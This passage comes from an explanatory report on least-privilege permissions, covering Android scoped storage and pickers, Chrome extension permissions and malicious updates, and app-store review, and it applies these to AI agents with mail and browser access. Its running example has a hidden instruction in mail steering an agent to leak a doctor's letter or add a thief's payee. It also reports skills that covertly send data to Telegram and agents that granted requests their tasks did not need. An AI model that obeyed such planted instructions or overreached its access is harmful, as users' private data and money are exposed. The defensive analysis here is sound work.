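These results are a reason not to let an agent approve its own requests for access. They do not prove that trying to finish the task causes the bad decisions, and the study proposes a separate approver but does not test one. Anthropic's March tests offer some support for separation, because the reviewer did worse on the set of overreaching actions when it could also read Claude's explanations and tool results. The forged note about the plumber's account could still mislead a separate approver if it read the same mail.

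### The loss of transparency and control

People may object that automatic approval defeats the purpose of permissions. Users don't see the request, may never learn why the software allowed it, and cannot correct a mistake they don't know about.

Wu and colleagues share the concern about transparency and control, but argue that prompts cannot solve it for agents because one request may require more pieces of data than a person can reasonably judge one at a time. Earlier research they cite found that users of voice assistants wanted control but disliked frequent prompts and preferred automated permissions. In the August study of user-written rules, feeling in control was a poor guide to protection. Participants reported similarly high control in all three designs, although the rules blocked much less overreach.

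This reply works better for actions that users can easily undo than for serious ones such as payments. Automatic approval can still leave some decisions to the user. Wijesekera's version of Android listed access it had recently allowed, and let users override the predictor by setting a permission to "always", "only when in use" or "never". Claude Code's reviewer is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the user's environment, so a user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

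## Replacing broad access with narrower access

Prompts, rules and automatic reviewers are all ways to respond to a request for access. Sometimes a system can do without the request, as when pressing a "send" button also gives consent. Similarly, when a user attaches a photo to a message by picking it in a window that the phone controls, the phone can give the app only that photo.

### Letting the choice of an item grant access

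In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues applied this idea to a whole operating system. Their prototype lets an app choose where to put a camera button, but the system draws the button and receives the tap. Each tap takes one picture, which the system immediately passes to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't take another picture later, when the phone is pointing at something else.

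Because tapping the button grants access, the system has to make sure the user meant to tap it. An app cannot draw over the button. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for 200 milliseconds, which stops an app from putting it under a finger that is already coming down. The system also accepts input only from physical devices such as the touchscreen and keyboard, so other software cannot fake a tap.

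File access works similarly. The user taps "Choose content", and the system opens a picker where each storage app, such as Dropbox, displays its own files. When the user selects a file, the system fetches it from the storage app and delivers it to the app that requested it, without passing it through the picker.

Some tasks need access that continues after a single tap. To record a video, the user starts and stops access with the same button. A backup might run every 12 hours, so the user would set the schedule in a system control. For permanent access, Roesner and colleagues suggested extra confirmation and closer review by app stores.

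Researchers expected few apps to need permanent access to sensitive resources. In November 2011, they examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 62% of 143 uses of these resources directly followed a user action. For contacts, it was 18 of 24. Ninety-one apps needed access only after such an action. Of the remaining nine, three could use scheduled access and one could let the system display the data for it, which left five that needed permanent access.

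That 5% is probably too low for phones in general. The study covered resources such as the camera, location, text messages and contacts, but not files. The most popular apps also include few specialist tools, such as backup programs, and these tools later caused Android the most trouble.

The design also does not prevent a dishonest game from using location buttons as the squares of a tic-tac-toe board, so that players share their location by making a move. Once an app has an item, the system does not control where the app sends it.

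### The photo picker and the contact picker

Phones have adopted the idea one kind of data at a time. Google introduced a photo picker in Android 13, according to the Android Developers Blog (2025). Android 17 has one for contacts, and Android Authority notes that Apple had already made a similar change in iOS. Using the features that the Android Developers Blog (2026) describes, a payment app could get the plumber's phone number like this:

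1. The app asks Android for a contact, specifying that it needs only a phone number and that the user may select only one person.
2. Android opens the picker and displays the address book in it.
3. The user taps the plumber's name.
4. Android gives the app an address from which it can read that phone number for a limited time.

The contact picker keeps the rest of the address book private, and users no longer have to decide whether a payment app should have all their contacts.

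A photo picker doesn't protect users if apps can ignore it and request access to all their photos. Google therefore restricts broad photo permissions for apps on its store. Apps built for Android 13 or later may request these permissions only if a picker is not enough for their main function. Google made compliance mandatory for all developers on May 28, 2025.

### What apps could read before scoped storage

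Access to files was harder to narrow. Android keeps photos, downloads and many app files in an area called external storage, which was once a removable memory card and is now usually part of the phone's built-in storage. Before Android 10, an app had access to all of this area or none of it (Lei, Tuncay and colleagues, *ScopeVerif*, 2025). Even an app that needed only its own folder there had to request the storage permission, which also gave it access to other apps' folders.

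Attackers took advantage of this broad access. Some apps stored login credentials in external storage, where any app with the storage permission could copy them. Others kept software updates there, and the security company Check Point showed that a malicious app could replace another app's files before that app loaded them. Advertisers could also leave an identifier in a shared folder to track a person across apps.

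Android 10 introduced scoped storage in 2019. It routes file operations through a system component that can allow the operation, refuse it, or return a copy of the file without sensitive details. The table compares the old and new rules, including changes made in Android 11.

| What the app wants | Before Android 10 | Under scoped storage |
|---|---|---|
| Its own folder | Storage permission | No permission needed |
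| Photos, video and audio from other apps | Storage permission | A media interface called MediaStore, with the user's permission |
| One document | Storage permission | The system's file picker |
| A whole folder | Storage permission | A folder picker, which since Android 11 excludes the top-level folder and Download |
| Another app's own folder | Storage permission | No access |
| All shared files | Storage permission | "All files access", a special permission that Google reviews |

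Google had to slow the move to scoped storage. Sharkey and Grubb wrote in *Android Q Scoped Storage* (April 2019) that developers had asked for more time, so apps built for Android 9 or earlier would keep the old rules by default. Google would then require scoped storage for every app the following year. Android 11 still let apps built for Android 10 opt out, however, and Lei and colleagues date full enforcement to Android 12.

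Scoped storage in Android 10 stopped apps from opening a file by its path, the text that gives its location in the folders. Many existing code libraries work only with paths. In Android 11, Google let apps open media files by path again, according to Android Developers' *Storage updates in Android 11*.

### The exception for apps that need all files

In 2019, Sharkey and Grubb told developers of file managers to use the folder picker, which lets an app manage everything inside a folder the user selects. Android 11 then barred apps from requesting the top-level folder this way, so the picker could no longer give a file manager access to all of storage. By then Google had planned an exception. In February 2020, Android Police's *Scoped storage in Android 11 will have exemptions for older APIs* reported that file managers and backup apps would be able to request full access.

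Google's *Use of All files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* lists the kinds of apps that qualify: file managers, backup apps, antivirus apps, document managers, on-device search, file encryption and apps that move data to a new phone. The developer must show that the app would be "broken" or unusable without the access and explain why the narrower interfaces are not enough. Letting the user select individual files or accessing media does not qualify.

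Google may also grant a temporary exception to other apps if no alternative exists or the alternative would substantially harm an important feature. File synchronization, which keeps the same folder up to date on several devices, is not on Google's list of permitted uses. A sync app could argue that it resembles a backup app, since Google allows backup apps that need to reach several folders automatically. The sync app would keep its main function only if a reviewer agreed.

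### Why the substitutes were too slow for some apps

XDA Developers' *Dolphin Emulator devs warn of limited functionality* reports that the Dolphin emulator, which runs Nintendo GameCube and Wii games on other devices, took more than ten times as long to load its list of games with the Storage Access Framework, the system behind Android's file and folder pickers. Dolphin's developers also had to drop features such as custom folder locations.

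The slower game list was tolerable because it still loaded in seconds. But other parts of the emulator read and write files constantly. In *Please move app data folder* (2022), the Dolphin developer JosJuice explained that using the framework for the emulated Wii's internal storage "would kill emulation performance". A developer of PPSSPP, which runs PlayStation Portable games, made a similar complaint in *Performance Issue*, adding that Google would not allow the app on its store if it went back to the old method. The developer was not sure that storage had caused the stutter one user reported.

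Google acknowledged that narrower file access could reduce speed. The Android Open Source Project's *Scoped storage* has a heading "Privacy over performance" and states that most common tasks run equally fast on suitably tuned phones, but that Android 11 can be slower in tests of particular file operations, such as reading from random places in a file. An October 2020 update sped up file managers, backup apps and similar tools, but only if they held the all-files permission, so apps that Google refused this permission did not get the improvement.

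### Syncthing loses its place on Google Play

Syncthing copies folders directly between a person's devices, and its users often want to sync folders that belong to other apps. In *Syncthing-Fork slow due to Android filesystem abstraction layer*, one user describes a note-taking app that keeps thousands of tiny files in one folder, and mentions folders that users can't move because WhatsApp and other apps created them. MediaStore doesn't help with notes, and picking files one at a time would defeat the purpose of syncing.

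Syncthing-Fork, an independent version of the Android app, faced Google's review first. Its developer, Catfriend1, posted the rejection in *Big G disallowed the app on the store*. Google had found "Access to device storage not required" and recommended the system file picker or MediaStore. Catfriend1 replied that the app contains a separate compiled program that needs storage access to do its main job. In 2019, Google had advised developers using such programs to locate each media file in the app's Java or Kotlin code, then pass the open file to the program. Syncthing's program scans folders for changes itself, so following that advice would probably have required rewriting much of it.

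In November 2023, after disputes with Google over a location permission, Catfriend1 decided to close the app's developer account. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, was still building new versions of the app in November 2025 (F-Droid build log, 2025).

The maintainer of the official Syncthing app for Android, whom It's FOSS names as Simon Frei, announced in *Discontinuing syncthing-android* that the app's last release would come in December 2024. He wrote that Google had made publishing on its store "something between hard and impossible", but also that nobody was actively maintaining the app and that it had seen no significant development for a long time. He called the loss of normal release channels a further discouragement, not the only reason. The case shows how an app store's review process can lead a volunteer project already short of people to shut down, but it doesn't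 show that scoped storage alone ended the app.

### Nextcloud gets its permission back

Nextcloud makes file storage software that people and organizations can run on their own servers. Its Android app, which about a million people had installed from Google's store, could automatically upload any kind of file from the phone. According to Nextcloud, Google refused an update in September 2024 and told the company to give up all-files access and use the Storage Access Framework or MediaStore. Nextcloud appealed without success, then released a version that could upload only photos and videos.

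The narrower version also needed a permission that the broad one did not, so users had one more request to judge. Nextcloud developer Tobias Kaminsky explained that the app now had to request a "location" permission to upload photos with the record of where the user had taken them.

MediaStore covers only media, so Nextcloud was right that it could not replace the access the app had lost. Its objection to the Storage Access Framework was less convincing. Nextcloud wrote that the framework is for exposing an app's own files to other apps, but the framework also lets an app open a folder that the user selects, so Nextcloud could probably have offered automatic uploads from some folders. It could not have included the Download folder, where many people's documents end up.

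According to Nextcloud, Google gave security as its reason. Nextcloud did not believe this, saying that it had never heard of a security concern about the feature and that Google's own apps and those of other large companies still had the permission. It accused Google of using its control of the store to weaken a competitor. The complaint does not prove that motive, but Google does have a conflict of interest, because it sells file storage and decides which rival storage apps may read a phone's files.

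Nextcloud spent months on appeals before publishing its complaint in May 2025. On May 15, Google offered to restore the permission. Nextcloud prepared a test release for that evening and planned the full update for the following week. Google made the offer only after the complaint was public, and a smaller developer might not get the same attention.

### How much excess access remained

Scoped storage cut the number of "attack operations" in Android's external storage by 54% to 71%, according to *PolyScope* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023). These are file operations that the access rules permit and that one app could use against another. The study covered eight freshly installed versions of Android, three from Google and five from other manufacturers.

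A few apps that still used the old rules accounted for many of the remaining attack operations. Lee and colleagues calculated that moving every app to scoped storage would remove another 12% to 28% of the attack operations. On the other manufacturers' phones, it would also cut the number of apps and other untrusted parties able to carry them out by more than 65%. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities caused by the partial adoption of scoped storage. The phones were newly set up, so the results exclude apps that people add themselves, and they count operations that the rules permit, whether or not anyone exploits them.

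The file picker also had a flaw, described by Lei and colleagues, that file managers such as MiXplorer commonly used to reach other apps' folders. Android 12 stopped apps from requesting the folder that contains them all, but still accepted requests for the folders inside it. Android 13 blocked requests for two of those, but not for the folders inside them. Google fixed the known versions of the flaw in Android 14. Users of file managers evidently still wanted this access, and developers provided it for as long as they could.

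### Listing the broad uses first

Most apps that open a file need only the one the user picks, so a backup program's need to read everything doesn't justify giving them all the same access. But Google removed broad access before it had a working replacement for everyone who needed it. It then brought back file paths, added an exception and improved speed for the apps that qualified. Google could have identified most of these problems in advance by listing legitimate uses, since file managers and backup programs were already familiar in 2019.

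For each use on such a list, the designer should ask whether the user can select the items when they are needed. Someone attaching an invoice can, but someone backing up a phone wants the program to find files they have forgotten. The designer also needs to know whether the work continues while the user is away, how many files it involves, and how fast it has to be. Dolphin's developers could use the framework for the game list but not for the Wii's storage, so a test with a few files would have missed the problem. The designer should also check whether the files belong to another app that can't move them, and whether the program relies on code that expects ordinary file paths.

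If a picker fails on any of these points, the designer can try a folder grant or a schedule before resorting to an exception. The exception should describe the function that needs broad access. For example, "automatically copies files from several folders" covers both sync and backup apps, whereas with a list of product types, a reviewer would have to decide which type Syncthing is.

### Giving an agent one thread, one folder or a whole account

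An agent's access to mail can be narrowed in the same way. For each of three grants, the table shows what the assistant could do with the plumber's invoice and what a hostile instruction hidden in a message could expose.

| Access | How the assistant gets the invoice | What it cannot do | Mail at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mail thread | The user picks the thread | Find other unpaid bills | That thread |
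| One mail folder | It searches the folder where the user keeps invoices | Notice an invoice filed elsewhere | All the invoices |
| The whole mailbox | It searches everything | Nothing that involves reading mail | Everything, including the doctor's letter |

An assistant could help the user find the right thread. Roesner and colleagues' picker included a search box that sent the user's query to each storage app and combined the results. With email, the assistant could supply the query, such as "plumber invoice". The mail service would show the matching threads to the user but not to the assistant, and release only the one the user taps.

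The tap has to come from the user, because agents that operate a phone or computer can press buttons themselves. In the August 2026 tests of permission dialogs, such agents granted many requests that their tasks did not require. Roesner and colleagues' rule that only physical input counts would stop an agent from choosing which mail it can access. The rule would not protect a user who picks the thread containing the forged note, so the payment still needs a separate check.

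Current products provide some folder-level limits on access. For example, users can give Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, permission to read or delete files in a particular folder. When Michael and Roesner tried it, new sessions did not inherit permissions from earlier ones. But old sessions kept theirs when a user returned to them, and the app offered no way to withdraw those permissions, so access to a folder could last much longer than the task.

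Of the research systems surveyed, MiniScope comes closest to calculating least privilege directly. It uses an optimization program to find the smallest set of permissions a task requires.

A different approach is to narrow what an agent does with the access it already has. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the skills that users add to agents. One such skill tracks and charts periods of concentrated work. When a user asks to see the chart, the skill's instructions also direct the agent to send it to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and its command history.

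SkillScope treats an action as excessive for a given request if it meets either of two conditions:

excessive = not authorized by the request, or unnecessary for the task

To test the second condition, the program generates tasks that the skill could perform, runs them with and without the action, and checks whether the user still gets what they asked for. Sending a report to an outside service would pass if the user had asked to share the report.

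The researchers ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them, or about 10%. SkillScope then rewrote skills so that the excessive actions would run only when a request called for them. This reduced the number of excessive actions in the test tasks by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. Making the actions conditional instead of deleting them kept them available for requests that the generated tasks had not covered. However, a condition written into a skill's instructions may work only if the model follows it, unlike a limit set by the mail service.

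Some tasks will always need the whole mailbox. An assistant that sorts new mail every morning can't rely on the user to pick each message, and one that looks for forgotten subscriptions has to search years of receipts. If a mail provider replaced full access with access only to threads the user selects, it would break both, much as Android broke sync apps. The provider could instead give the sorting assistant scheduled access to new messages only, without permission to send or delete. It could give the subscription search read access to the whole mailbox for an hour. Before limiting that search to known shops, the provider would need to check how many receipts come from senders it doesn't recognize.

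## Controlling access to every website: browser extensions

Some agents can reach the user's mail without a connector because they work in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to webmail, the bank and perhaps a medical site. The mail provider cannot easily limit such an agent to one thread or folder, because the agent's requests look like the user's own. Browser extensions have had this kind of access for years, which makes them the closest precedent.

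### What access to all websites allows

Chrome warns users that some extensions can "read and change all your data on all websites". The warning appears when an extension's host permissions cover every web address, for example through the pattern "https://\*/\*". Such an extension can read the user's webmail and record what the user types. It can also change what a bank's page displays, so that a user paying a plumber sees the plumber's account number while the payment goes to someone else.

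An extension with permission to access every website can request data from any of them, regardless of which one the user is visiting (Heule, 2015). For example, an ad blocker could request data from the user's bank while the user is reading a newspaper's website.

Browsers isolate extensions from one another, so a malicious extension cannot open a password manager's stored data. But when the password manager fills in a login form, another extension with access to that page can read the password, according to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025).

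Chrome has three ways to narrow this access.

| Form of access | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Named sites | The developer lists particular sites in the manifest, or the user restricts the extension to them | A password manager has to work on sites nobody can list in advance |
| On click | The extension can use the current tab after the user clicks it, until the user leaves the site or closes the tab | An ad blocker has to act on every page without a click |
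| Optional permissions | The extension requests more sites when the user turns on a feature that needs them | It saves nothing if the main feature needs every site |

Access on click works like the camera button in Roesner and colleagues' prototype, but it grants broader access than a photo picker does. If the user clicks a translation tool on the webmail page, the tool can read everything on that page, not just the sentence the user wants to translate.

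In Chrome, users can change which sites an extension can access under "Site access" on its details page. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, advises them to ask whether the extension needs access to every site to do its job. For instance, a grammar checker may need to read the text a person writes, but a PDF converter doesn't need to read their email.

### How much access extensions have held

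Chrome's permission system grew out of a study of Firefox extensions, which then ran with all the user's privileges and could read and write any file on the computer and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% did not need all of these privileges.

Taking the extra privileges away would have been difficult, because 76% of the extensions used functions that were more powerful than necessary. For example, if an extension saves its settings with a function that can write to any file, blocking that function also stops the extension from saving its settings. Barth and colleagues therefore designed a new system, which Chrome adopted. It gave extensions limited privileges, divided each one into separate parts and isolated them from web pages.

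The design mainly defended against honest developers' mistakes. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) reviewed 100 Chrome extensions and found vulnerabilities in 40. An attacker who exploits such a flaw gains only the permissions the extension holds. This limits the damage if the extension can access only one site, but does little if it can access every site.

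Heule found that 71.6% of the 500 most popular Chrome extensions needed access to data on any site. The share across the whole store was probably much lower. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* reports that 12,576 of 101,414 extensions collected in 2022, or about 12%, could insert scripts into any page. The two figures come from different years and measure slightly different abilities, but popularity probably explains much of the gap. Most extensions in the store have fewer than 100 users, so the figure for popular extensions is a better guide to what people have in their browsers.

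In a 2022 study, Picazo-Sanchez found that only 39.8% of the Chrome extensions analyzed complied with least privilege, the principle that software should have only the permissions it needs. But removing unused permissions, as researchers did when they measured excess access in phone apps, would not restrict an ad blocker or password manager that uses its access to every site.

Users also learn little about an extension's risk from the all-sites warning, because so many extensions trigger it. A developer made this complaint in *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* (2016). The developer wrote that many users had learned to ignore the warning, others had been scared into giving up extensions, and some installed only those from brands they knew. This is one developer's impression, not a survey, but users ignoring the warning is consistent with the research on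 habituation.

Heule proposed restricting what an extension can do with data after reading it. The browser would let many extensions read pages without asking permission, but would stop them from sending that data out unless the user chose to share it. Permission requests would then be rare enough to be meaningful. The idea also suits an AI agent, which may have to read a whole webmail page to find an invoice but doesn't need to send the rest of the page anywhere.

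### Harmful extensions in the Chrome Web Store

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) studied extensions that were in Google's store between July 2020 and May 2023. Its data include 10,426 extensions that Google removed for containing malware, 15,404 that it removed for breaking store policies, and 184 with known vulnerabilities. Together these had about 346 million users, including 280 million for the malware. The number of people affected was smaller, because someone with several of these extensions is counted once for each.

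The malware extensions had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Users' ratings did not help identify them, since the median among rated extensions was almost exactly 5 out of 5 for both malware and harmless ones. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez, 2024) reports that 86% of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones Google had already vetted.

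Harmful extensions tended to request more access. The median number of browser functions requested was four for malware extensions and one for harmless extensions. But permission to access every site was the most common host permission among harmless extensions, so it was not a reliable sign of malice. Malware more often listed individual Google addresses, including Gmail. A quarter of the malware extensions listed 198 or more addresses.

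Hsu and colleagues suggest that malicious developers may have avoided the all-sites permission because it leads to a more thorough review. However, large families of nearly identical extensions influenced this result, including a group of 1,130 that requested the same kind of list of Google sites. A rule that flagged only all-sites access would have missed these extensions, even though access to Gmail alone is enough to read a person's mail.

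Users approve some harmful extensions because the developers promise a simple service. *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users* (Arntz, 2026) describes 319 extensions that a researcher at the security company Socket identified. Advertisements presented them as PDF converters, manual finders or safe search tools. Many sent users' searches through the operators' servers before passing them to Yahoo or Bing, so the operators earned referral payments and could see the searches. The 13.4 million figure is an estimate of installations over a decade, not of people affected at one time.

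### Why approval at installation does not last

Chrome updates extensions automatically. If a new version needs permissions that trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Otherwise, the user usually sees nothing, even if the developer has replaced all the code. Someone who approves an extension's access to every site is therefore approving every later version that needs no further access.

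Attackers can have an extension request broad permissions before they need them. *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026), by the security company DomainTools, describes an extension that impersonated Google's Authenticator app. The extension worked, but it requested broad permissions it didn't need and contained unused connections to outside servers. DomainTools concluded that its operators could later send a malicious update without asking users for more access.

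Refusing unnecessary permissions makes such an update harder. Hsu and colleagues found an extension with the same code as a malicious one, but it lacked two permissions that the harmful part required, so that part could not run. A small change to the manifest could have activated it.

**Sale to a new owner.** Users may trust an extension because of its developer, but the developer can sell it. QuickLens, an extension for searching the screen with Google Lens, went up for sale in October 2025, two days after it was published, according to The Hacker News (2026). It changed owners on February 1, 2026, and received a malicious update on February 17. The extension kept its original features, so users had little reason to notice the change.

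QuickLens had about 7,000 users and had carried a "featured" badge in Google's store, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*. The update expanded its permissions, removed security protections from the pages users visited, and tried to steal data from cryptocurrency wallets. Any new warning from Chrome would have described the permissions, not the change of owner.

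On December 24, 2024, attackers tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, and gained access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. They published a malicious version of its extension, which browsers installed as a normal update. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025), the attackers got in when a developer authorized a malicious third-party application. Users give the same kind of approval when they connect an AI agent to a mailbox.

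*Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) reports that the malicious code was active for just over 25 hours. It could steal cookies and logged-in sessions, which can let an attacker use an account without its password. According to Cyberhaven's early findings, the attackers wanted access to social media advertising accounts and AI services. The company detected the attack late on December 25, removed the malicious version from the store and sent out a clean one through the same automatic updates.

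Researchers found the same code in at least 35 extensions besides Cyberhaven's, and the campaign affected about 2.6 million users in total, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025).

**Malicious updates from the original developer.** Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes a larger case, in which a group built up audiences with working extensions and later turned them malicious, without a sale or a stolen account. Five of its extensions, with 300,000 users, had behaved normally since 2018. An update in mid-2024 made them check every hour for new code to run, and they recorded the websites people visited. An inspection before then might have found nothing wrong.

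In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million installations, after a security company discovered hidden, inactive code for collecting browsing history. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports no evidence that any data had left users' browsers.

Stopping automatic updates would not solve the problem, because users also need fixes to arrive quickly. Hsu and colleagues found that half of the extensions with vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021 were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later. Cyberhaven's fix reached users through an automatic update, as the attack had.

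### What Manifest V3 changed

Google's main technical response was Manifest V3, a new set of rules for what Chrome extensions can do. Google announced it in 2018 and said it would improve privacy, security and performance, partly because a significant share of extensions had turned malicious. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome disabled extensions built for the old version in July 2025, and Google removed the last of them from its store on August 31, 2026.

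| What changed | Under Manifest V2 | Under Manifest V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the code | An extension could download code and run it | All code must be in the package that the developer submits to the store |
| Blocking network requests | The extension could inspect each request and decide whether to stop it | The extension gives Chrome a list of rules, and Chrome applies them |
| Background work | A background page could run continuously | A "service worker" runs when needed and can stop in between |

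The first change makes review more meaningful because the reviewer can see the code that will run. The second lets an ad blocker block ads without seeing every request. Under Manifest V2, an ad blocker checked each address the browser was about to contact against its own list. Under Manifest V3, it can give Chrome the list in advance and let Chrome do the checking.

Ad-blocker developers objected that fixed rules would make it harder to respond to new kinds of advertising. The number of rules was also limited. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) gives the limits as 30,000 predefined rules for one extension and 330,000 shared among all the extensions in a browser. Developers worried that ads would briefly appear while a service worker was inactive. Many users and developers suspected Google's motives because it earns money from advertising. Google later raised the rule limits and changed how long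 service workers could run.

*Privacy vs. Profit* tested whether ad blocking had become worse. Starting in November 2024, the researchers compared the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin on 114 websites with ads. They opened each site in several browsers at the same time, one without an ad blocker and the others with different blockers. To measure how much each blocker removed, they subtracted the ads and trackers that remained from the number in the browser without one. They repeated the whole test ten times.

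On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads per site, a difference that was not statistically significant. The overall difference in trackers blocked was not significant either, although the new version of Stands blocked about six more per site than the old one. Two further samples, of 191 and 185 sites, gave similar results. But the new versions left more empty spaces where ads had been.

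These results count against the prediction that Manifest V3 would ruin ad blocking in general. But the researchers excluded sites that tried to stop people from using ad blockers. Those sites may change their methods often, so a blocker that can judge each request should have the greatest advantage there.

The test also compared uBlock Origin with uBlock Origin Lite, a separate extension that lacks some of the original's features. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* notes that Chrome users would lose "dynamic filtering". A count of ads on ordinary sites may not reflect that loss. The original received its last stable Chrome release in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls* (2026).

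The effect on malicious extensions is less clear. Hsu and colleagues' records end in May 2023, and about 62% of extensions still used Manifest V2 that July, so their figures cannot show what happened after the change. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) found that attackers had adapted to the new rules and could still steal data and redirect users, but this does not show whether malicious extensions became more or less common.

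Manifest V3's effect may be limited. Its ban on downloaded code addresses the method ShadyPanda used, but does not stop an attacker from getting a malicious update through the store, as happened to Cyberhaven. Manifest V3 also kept host permissions, so an extension that can no longer block requests can still read the user's mail if it has access to the webmail page.

### How browser agents limit sites and actions

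Unlike host permissions, the limits in browser agents often apply to a single task or to particular actions.

| Product and mode | Limit on sites | Limit on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension | Host permissions, which last until someone changes them | Few limits within an approved site |
| Claude in Chrome, manual mode in the older side panel | A plan for the task names the sites, and Claude asks before visiting others | Claude asks before sensitive actions |
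| Claude in Chrome, automatic mode | Claude can move between sites without asking about each one | A safety check on each action, with explicit permission for the most serious |
| ChatGPT's agent mode | Michael and Roesner found no permission setting for its browser | Confirmation before high-impact actions, and required supervision on certain sites |

Limiting access to a list of sites for each task is closer to least privilege than permanently allowing access to every site. ChatGPT's agent mode limits access in another way, by using a remote browser that is not automatically logged in to every account already open on the user's computer. The agent can still use any account the user logs in to in the remote browser.

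A site limit also stops some attacks that an action check might miss. Suppose the agent may visit only the webmail site and the bank's site while it pays the plumber, and a message contains a hidden instruction to copy the doctor's letter to a stranger's website. If software outside the model enforces the limit, the agent cannot open that website, even if it tries to follow the instruction.

But the agent could still email the letter to the stranger, because sending mail happens on the webmail site. It could also add the thief's account on the bank's site. To prevent this, the product has to distinguish between actions on the same site, such as reading and sending a message. A connector can do that with separate scopes for reading and sending, but a browser agent has to work out what each button does. A button labeled "Continue" might open the next page of a form or complete a payment.

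Opening a page can also leak data, even if the agent never presses "send". A web address can contain text, so an agent that can visit any site could send a stranger part of the doctor's letter by visiting an address that includes it. Limits on sites and limits on actions each prevent some harms that the other would miss.

Neither protects the user if the agent software itself changes. Claude in Chrome is an extension, so it also depends on automatic updates and the security of its developer's account.

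### When a connector should ask again

Connectors, like extensions, can change after a user approves them. The change may be even harder to notice than in an extension, because many connectors run on another company's server, where the company can replace the program without installing anything on the user's computer. The agent platform can compare the connector's current tools and descriptions with the ones the user approved, but it may be unable to inspect the code behind them.

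Asking the user about every change would produce too many prompts, and most changes are probably harmless. The extension cases suggest which changes are worth asking about.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wider scope or a tool with new powers | Keep the new access off until the user approves it | The user never agreed to it |
| A new owner | Suspend access and name the old and new owners | QuickLens turned malicious 16 days after its owner changed |
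| A new recipient or purpose for the user's data | Ask before sending any data under the new terms | The same permission can serve a different use |
| A tool description that changes what the agent will do | Have the platform review it, and ask the user if the effects are wider | The description can steer the agent without any change in scope |
| A repair with the same owner, powers and use of data | Install it automatically and keep a record | Delay would leave users exposed to the flaw |

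For the assistant that pays the plumber, an update that fixed misread invoice dates would not need a prompt. The user should see a prompt if an update included a new tool for adding payees, or if it sent copies of invoices to an analytics company, even if the connector still had permission only to read mail.

Google's store has moved part of the way toward the third rule. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced in July that developers must tell users if they change how they handle data after installation, and may collect only data strictly necessary for the extension's stated purpose. Google began enforcing the policy on August 1. However, the policy requires disclosure instead of fresh consent, and a dishonest developer may not disclose the change.

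Asking users to consent again would not have stopped the Cyberhaven attack either. The developer's name was the same, and users had no reason to distrust an update from a security company. They would have had to judge something they could not see. The platform and the developer have to handle that risk, for instance by requiring a second employee to approve each release, sending it to a small group first, and letting the platform shut off a bad version at once. An urgent fix could skip the gradual release after a closer check.

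## Restricting sensitive access by store review

Before an app on Google Play can ask users for some sensitive permissions, its developer must convince a reviewer that the app's main purpose requires the access. If the reviewer refuses, the developer has to remove the request, and users never see a prompt. Google had already applied this kind of review to text messages and call logs when Syncthing-Fork and Nextcloud faced it for requesting access to all files.

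Users often misunderstand what a permission allows, and they can't check the reason a developer gives for wanting it. A store reviewer can ask for a demonstration, compare the app with similar ones and find out whether a method that needs less access would work. A refusal protects everyone who might have tapped "Allow" without thinking, but it also denies the feature to people who understood the risk and wanted it anyway.

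### The 2018 rules for text messages and call logs

Text messages often contain login codes, so an app that can read them may be able to get into the user's other accounts. On October 8, 2018, Google announced that only the app a user had chosen as the default for text messages could access them, and only the default calling app could access the call log. Enforcement would begin 90 days later, according to Bankhead (2018), a director at Google Play.

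Many apps had been requesting far more access than they used. An app that texts a code to confirm a phone number needs to see only that message, and Google's SMS Retriever already let apps verify the number without permission to read messages. An app that sends invitations can open the user's texting app with the message filled in, and the user then presses "send".

Developers who still wanted access had to fill in a declaration form. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, listed five things that reviewers considered:

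- whether an average user would understand why this type of app needs the data
- how much the feature benefits the user
- how important the permission is to the app's core functionality
- what risks would follow if every app with the same use had access
- whether a narrower alternative exists

Under the fourth consideration, Google can refuse a careful developer because of what careless ones might do with the same access. "Core functionality" means the app's main purpose, without which the app would be "broken" or unusable. The table shows how Google has applied these ideas to particular uses.

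| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| The user's default app for texts or calls, or default assistant | Permitted, but access must stop when the user chooses another default |
| Backup, task automation, caller ID, syncing messages with a computer | Temporary exception possible if the use is core to the app and has no alternative |
| Locating a lost phone, recording calls, predicting text on a keyboard | Not permitted |
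| Confirming a phone number by text message | Not permitted, because the SMS Retriever or typing in the code will do |

An AI assistant could qualify under the first row. If the user makes it the phone's default assistant and Google approves, it can request access to every text message on the phone.

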